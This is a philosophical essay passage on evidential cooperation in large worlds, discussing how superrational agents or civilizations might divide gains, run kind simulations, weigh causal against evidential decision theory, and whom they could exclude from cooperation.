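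Agents who differ must also agree on how to divide the gains. Oesterheld gives an example with three players who can send each other cake but can't communicate. Player 1 likes vanilla twice as much as strawberry, player 2 likes strawberry four times as much as vanilla, and player 3 likes both equally. They have two strawberry cakes and four vanilla cakes between them. If a cake of the less preferred flavour is worth 1 to players 1 and 2, and any cake is worth 1 to player 3, the cakes they start with are worth 3, 3 and 1 to them. One exchange would leave them with 5, 4 and 2, and another with 4, 4 and 3. Everyone gains from either exchange, but player 1 prefers the first and player 3 the second. Even if all three are willing to cooperate, they may send cakes that belong to different exchanges.

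Deciders face the same problem when they choose how much mercy to show. B could leave A one planet or a thousand. If B leaves one, that may be evidence only that C will leave B one, and C may have a different idea of what counts as an equivalent sacrifice. Oesterheld proposes that all the agents maximize the same weighted sum of everyone's preferences, with weights that give each agent an equal gain. To do this, they need some idea of what the others want.

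Treutlein (2023), in *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds*, treats this as a bargaining problem in which the agents are uncertain about each other's values and circumstances. In his summary, *Report on modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds*, he also investigates when there is a stable division of the gains and how to model what agents would do if they weren't cooperating. That default determines what counts as a gain. For example, if B would have left A alone anyway, B makes no concession by sparing A.

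Uncertainty about values also raises the threshold for giving. Suppose players' choices match 80 percent of the time on the original ladder, but a gift is worth $5 only if the giver correctly guesses what the next player wants, and nothing otherwise. Giving raises a player's chance of receiving a gift by 60 percentage points, which is worth $3 if every guess is right. Giving costs $2, so she should give only if she thinks the player above her has more than a two-thirds chance of guessing correctly. A decider that doesn't know what humans value might treat them badly while trying to be generous.

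### Kind simulations

Paul Almond, whose proposals Oesterheld quotes at length, applied this reasoning to simulators. In one version, a civilization that fears being in a simulation declines to build any. Its restraint is evidence that other civilizations are also restrained, which would mean that fewer simulations exist. In another, a civilization that hopes it is in a kind simulation runs many simulations and treats the people in them well, perhaps by protecting them from extinction or giving them an afterlife. Almond suggested that a civilization without enough computing power could set up a legal or corporate framework now to ensure that its descendants ran such simulations.

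Oesterheld objects that a civilization's choice may hardly affect its chance of being in a simulation. Suppose 10 percent of unsimulated civilizations run a million simulations each whatever we do, and another 1 percent do so only if we run simulations too. For every 100 unsimulated civilizations, there are then 10 million simulated ones if we abstain and 11 million if we run them. Either way, more than 99.99 percent of civilizations are simulated, so the version of the argument that depends on restraint fails.

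The kind version can survive this objection, because our choice might still affect how simulators treat the people they simulate. Suppose the simulations that exist regardless of our choice are all harsh, the ones that depend on it are all kind, and every simulation contains the same number of people in our situation. Running kind simulations then raises our chance of having a kind simulator from zero to about 9 percent. If each kind civilization ran only 1,000 simulations, the chance would be about 0.01 percent. The plan therefore requires kind civilizations to run simulations on roughly the same scale as harsh ones.

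The plan also requires suffering, which conflicts with its purpose. A simulation with no war or illness wouldn't improve my own prospects, because I already know that I am not in it. To make it more likely that someone with my evidence has a kind simulator, a civilization would have to simulate lives as painful as those in our history and then compensate people afterwards. The compensation could be an afterlife, since nothing in our history could rule one out. But a civilization that cared about the people it simulated might refuse to make them suffer first.

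### If only causes count

A defender of CDT rejects all of this reasoning, because a player's gift doesn't cause the player above her to give. Experiments on how well players do can't settle the matter, since the rival theories disagree only about what would have resulted from choices an agent didn't make. Oesterheld quotes the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky on this point.

Critics of CDT look for cases in which following it would plainly be a mistake. In one, Paul can press a button that kills every psychopath. He would like to live in a world without them, but he is confident that only a psychopath would press the button, and he would much rather live among psychopaths than die. A commenter on *ECL potential objections and FAQ* is not troubled by the case, saying that if he were satisfied that pressing the button would do good, he would see no reason to conclude from the act that he was a psychopath.

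Civilization B can make a similar reply. If B already knows from its history and plans that it is inclined to destroy weaker civilizations, destroying A tells it nothing new about itself or about civilizations like it. Its choice is evidence only to the extent that B was unsure what it would choose. Supporters of EDT can answer that an agent who is still deliberating usually is unsure.

Someone undecided between the theories can weight each by how likely she thinks it is to be right, say 20 percent for EDT and 80 percent for CDT. With perfectly matched choices on the original ladder, giving is $3 better according to EDT and $2 worse according to CDT, so on her weighted average it is $1 worse. If the gift were worth $50, giving would be $48 better according to EDT and still $2 worse according to CDT, so on average it would be $8 better. If it makes sense to average values across the two theories,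 a small chance that EDT is right can therefore be enough to favor giving when the possible gain is large.

CDT can also recommend kindness when the decider can observe one's conduct. A simulator could see how the people in its simulation treat animals or prisoners and reward those who are kind. Their conduct would then affect their treatment even if they did not resemble the simulator. But a simulator could just as easily reward something else, such as obedience or entertaining behaviour.

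### Whose choices match

Oesterheld expects agents with very different values to make correlated choices if they decide in similar ways. DiGiovanni (2025), in *Why Evidential Cooperation in Large Worlds might not be action-guiding*, doubts that humans can rely on this. He proposes a model of decision-making in which an agent's choices are plausibly much more correlated with those of agents who share its values than with those of other agents.

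Jim Buhler argues in *Why I think ECL shouldn't make you update your cause prio* that when two agents' decisions are closely linked, the cause is usually a shared origin, such as the same genes, experiences or design, which will tend to give them similar values too. In his example, Alice plays a prisoner's dilemma after lunch against herself before lunch, and another against a superrational stranger from elsewhere in the universe. Her choice is much more likely to match her earlier self's than the stranger's.

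Buhler also thinks such links are fragile. He argues that two agents' decisions are linked only if the agents have compatible decision theories, similar ways of forming beliefs, and compatible evidence about the link. Alice's mood, or the tone of voice in which someone explained the argument to her, might change what she concluded. He wrote the essay in 2023 and later published it with a warning that it might no longer reflect his views.

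Suppose, for example, that 10 percent of potential deciders share my values, and my choosing mercy makes each of them 80 percentage points more likely to be merciful. For the other 90 percent, the increase is 5 points. If I don't know which kind I face, the average increase is 12.5 points, so receiving mercy has to be worth at least eight times what I give up by showing it.

Even this may overstate the value of my choice. If the deciders who share my values care about weaker minds for their own sake, they would probably spare me whether or not they thought about superrationality. Without their contribution, the increase is only 4.5 points, and I would have to gain about 22 times as much from receiving mercy as I lose by showing it. The objection is weaker when agents are selfish in the same way. Each player on the ladder wants money for herself, so the players can be closely correlated and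 still need each other's gifts.

A defender of evidential cooperation can reply to Buhler that the choice need not depend on every detail of an agent's thinking. Many different minds could arrive at a simple general policy, such as helping others whenever a small sacrifice would benefit them greatly. Alice may change her mind about a particular gift after lunch without abandoning the policy. But the simpler the policy, the less it implies about a particular case. Two civilizations could both follow this one and disagree about whether giving up a planet is a small sacrifice.

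Correlations could be negative, so that sparing A would be evidence that C would destroy B. Oesterheld considers this unlikely. If we learned that one randomly chosen agent had cooperated, we would normally raise our estimate of how many others do. Mathematics also limits how negative the correlations in a group can be. If A always does the opposite of B, and B always does the opposite of C, then A and C always do the same thing. In a large group, the average correlation can therefore be strongly positive but only slightly negative. This limit applies to averages, so a particular decider's choices could still tend to be the opposite of mine.

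Experiments on people give mixed evidence about whether anyone reasons this way. Oesterheld cites research on one-shot prisoner's dilemmas where 97 percent of participants defected when they knew the other player had defected, and 84 percent defected when they knew the other player had cooperated. When they didn't know, only 63 percent defected. A purely causal reasoner who would defect in either case has no reason to cooperate when she is uncertain, but a superrational reasoner does, because her choice is evidence about the other player's choice only until she learns what it was. The usual explanation is that the participants were irrational. Oesterheld doubts that people have strong superrational intuitions in everyday life, and infers that the few who take such reasoning seriously are not strongly correlated with the average person.

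There may also be no fact about how strong a correlation is. One person might think that her giving makes the player above her 50 percentage points more likely to give, while an equally careful observer estimates 10. With the original payoffs, the first estimate favours giving and the second favours keeping. Since each player chooses only once, nobody can observe what the player above would have done had she chosen differently. For computer programs or laboratory subjects, we could at least record how often similar players make the same choice. Nobody has such records for deciders, so the disagreement may never end.

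### Whom a superrational decider can leave out

A mind can reason superrationally and still treat the weak badly, as Oesterheld's sadists can. If the minds that decide its own treatment are likely to match how it treats rivals but not how it treats harmless primitives, it can cooperate with the rivals and take the primitives' planets.

Oesterheld accepts one restriction of this kind. He argues that superrational agents can safely exclude anyone who doesn't cooperate superrationally, because each knows that the exclusion will never apply to it. Any stricter rule would be risky, because an agent that looks for a rule that benefits it at the expense of other superrational agents has reason to believe that they are doing the same.

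This exclusion covers many of the weak. Oesterheld mentions young children, animals and the philosophers who follow CDT even against their own copies. He thinks we should care about all of them, but for moral reasons separate from superrationality. In the opening example, if B discovers that nobody in civilization A reasons superrationally, B can destroy A without gaining evidence that C will treat a superrational civilization like B badly.

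The exclusion could also apply to most humans, if Oesterheld is right that few of us reason this way. A person may be kind to animals in the hope that a decider will be kind to her, but unlike her, the animals can't reason about the choices of whoever decides their treatment. If the decider spares only those who reason as it does, her treatment of animals is poor evidence of how it will treat her. Better evidence would be how she treats people who are weaker than she is but able to follow the same argument.
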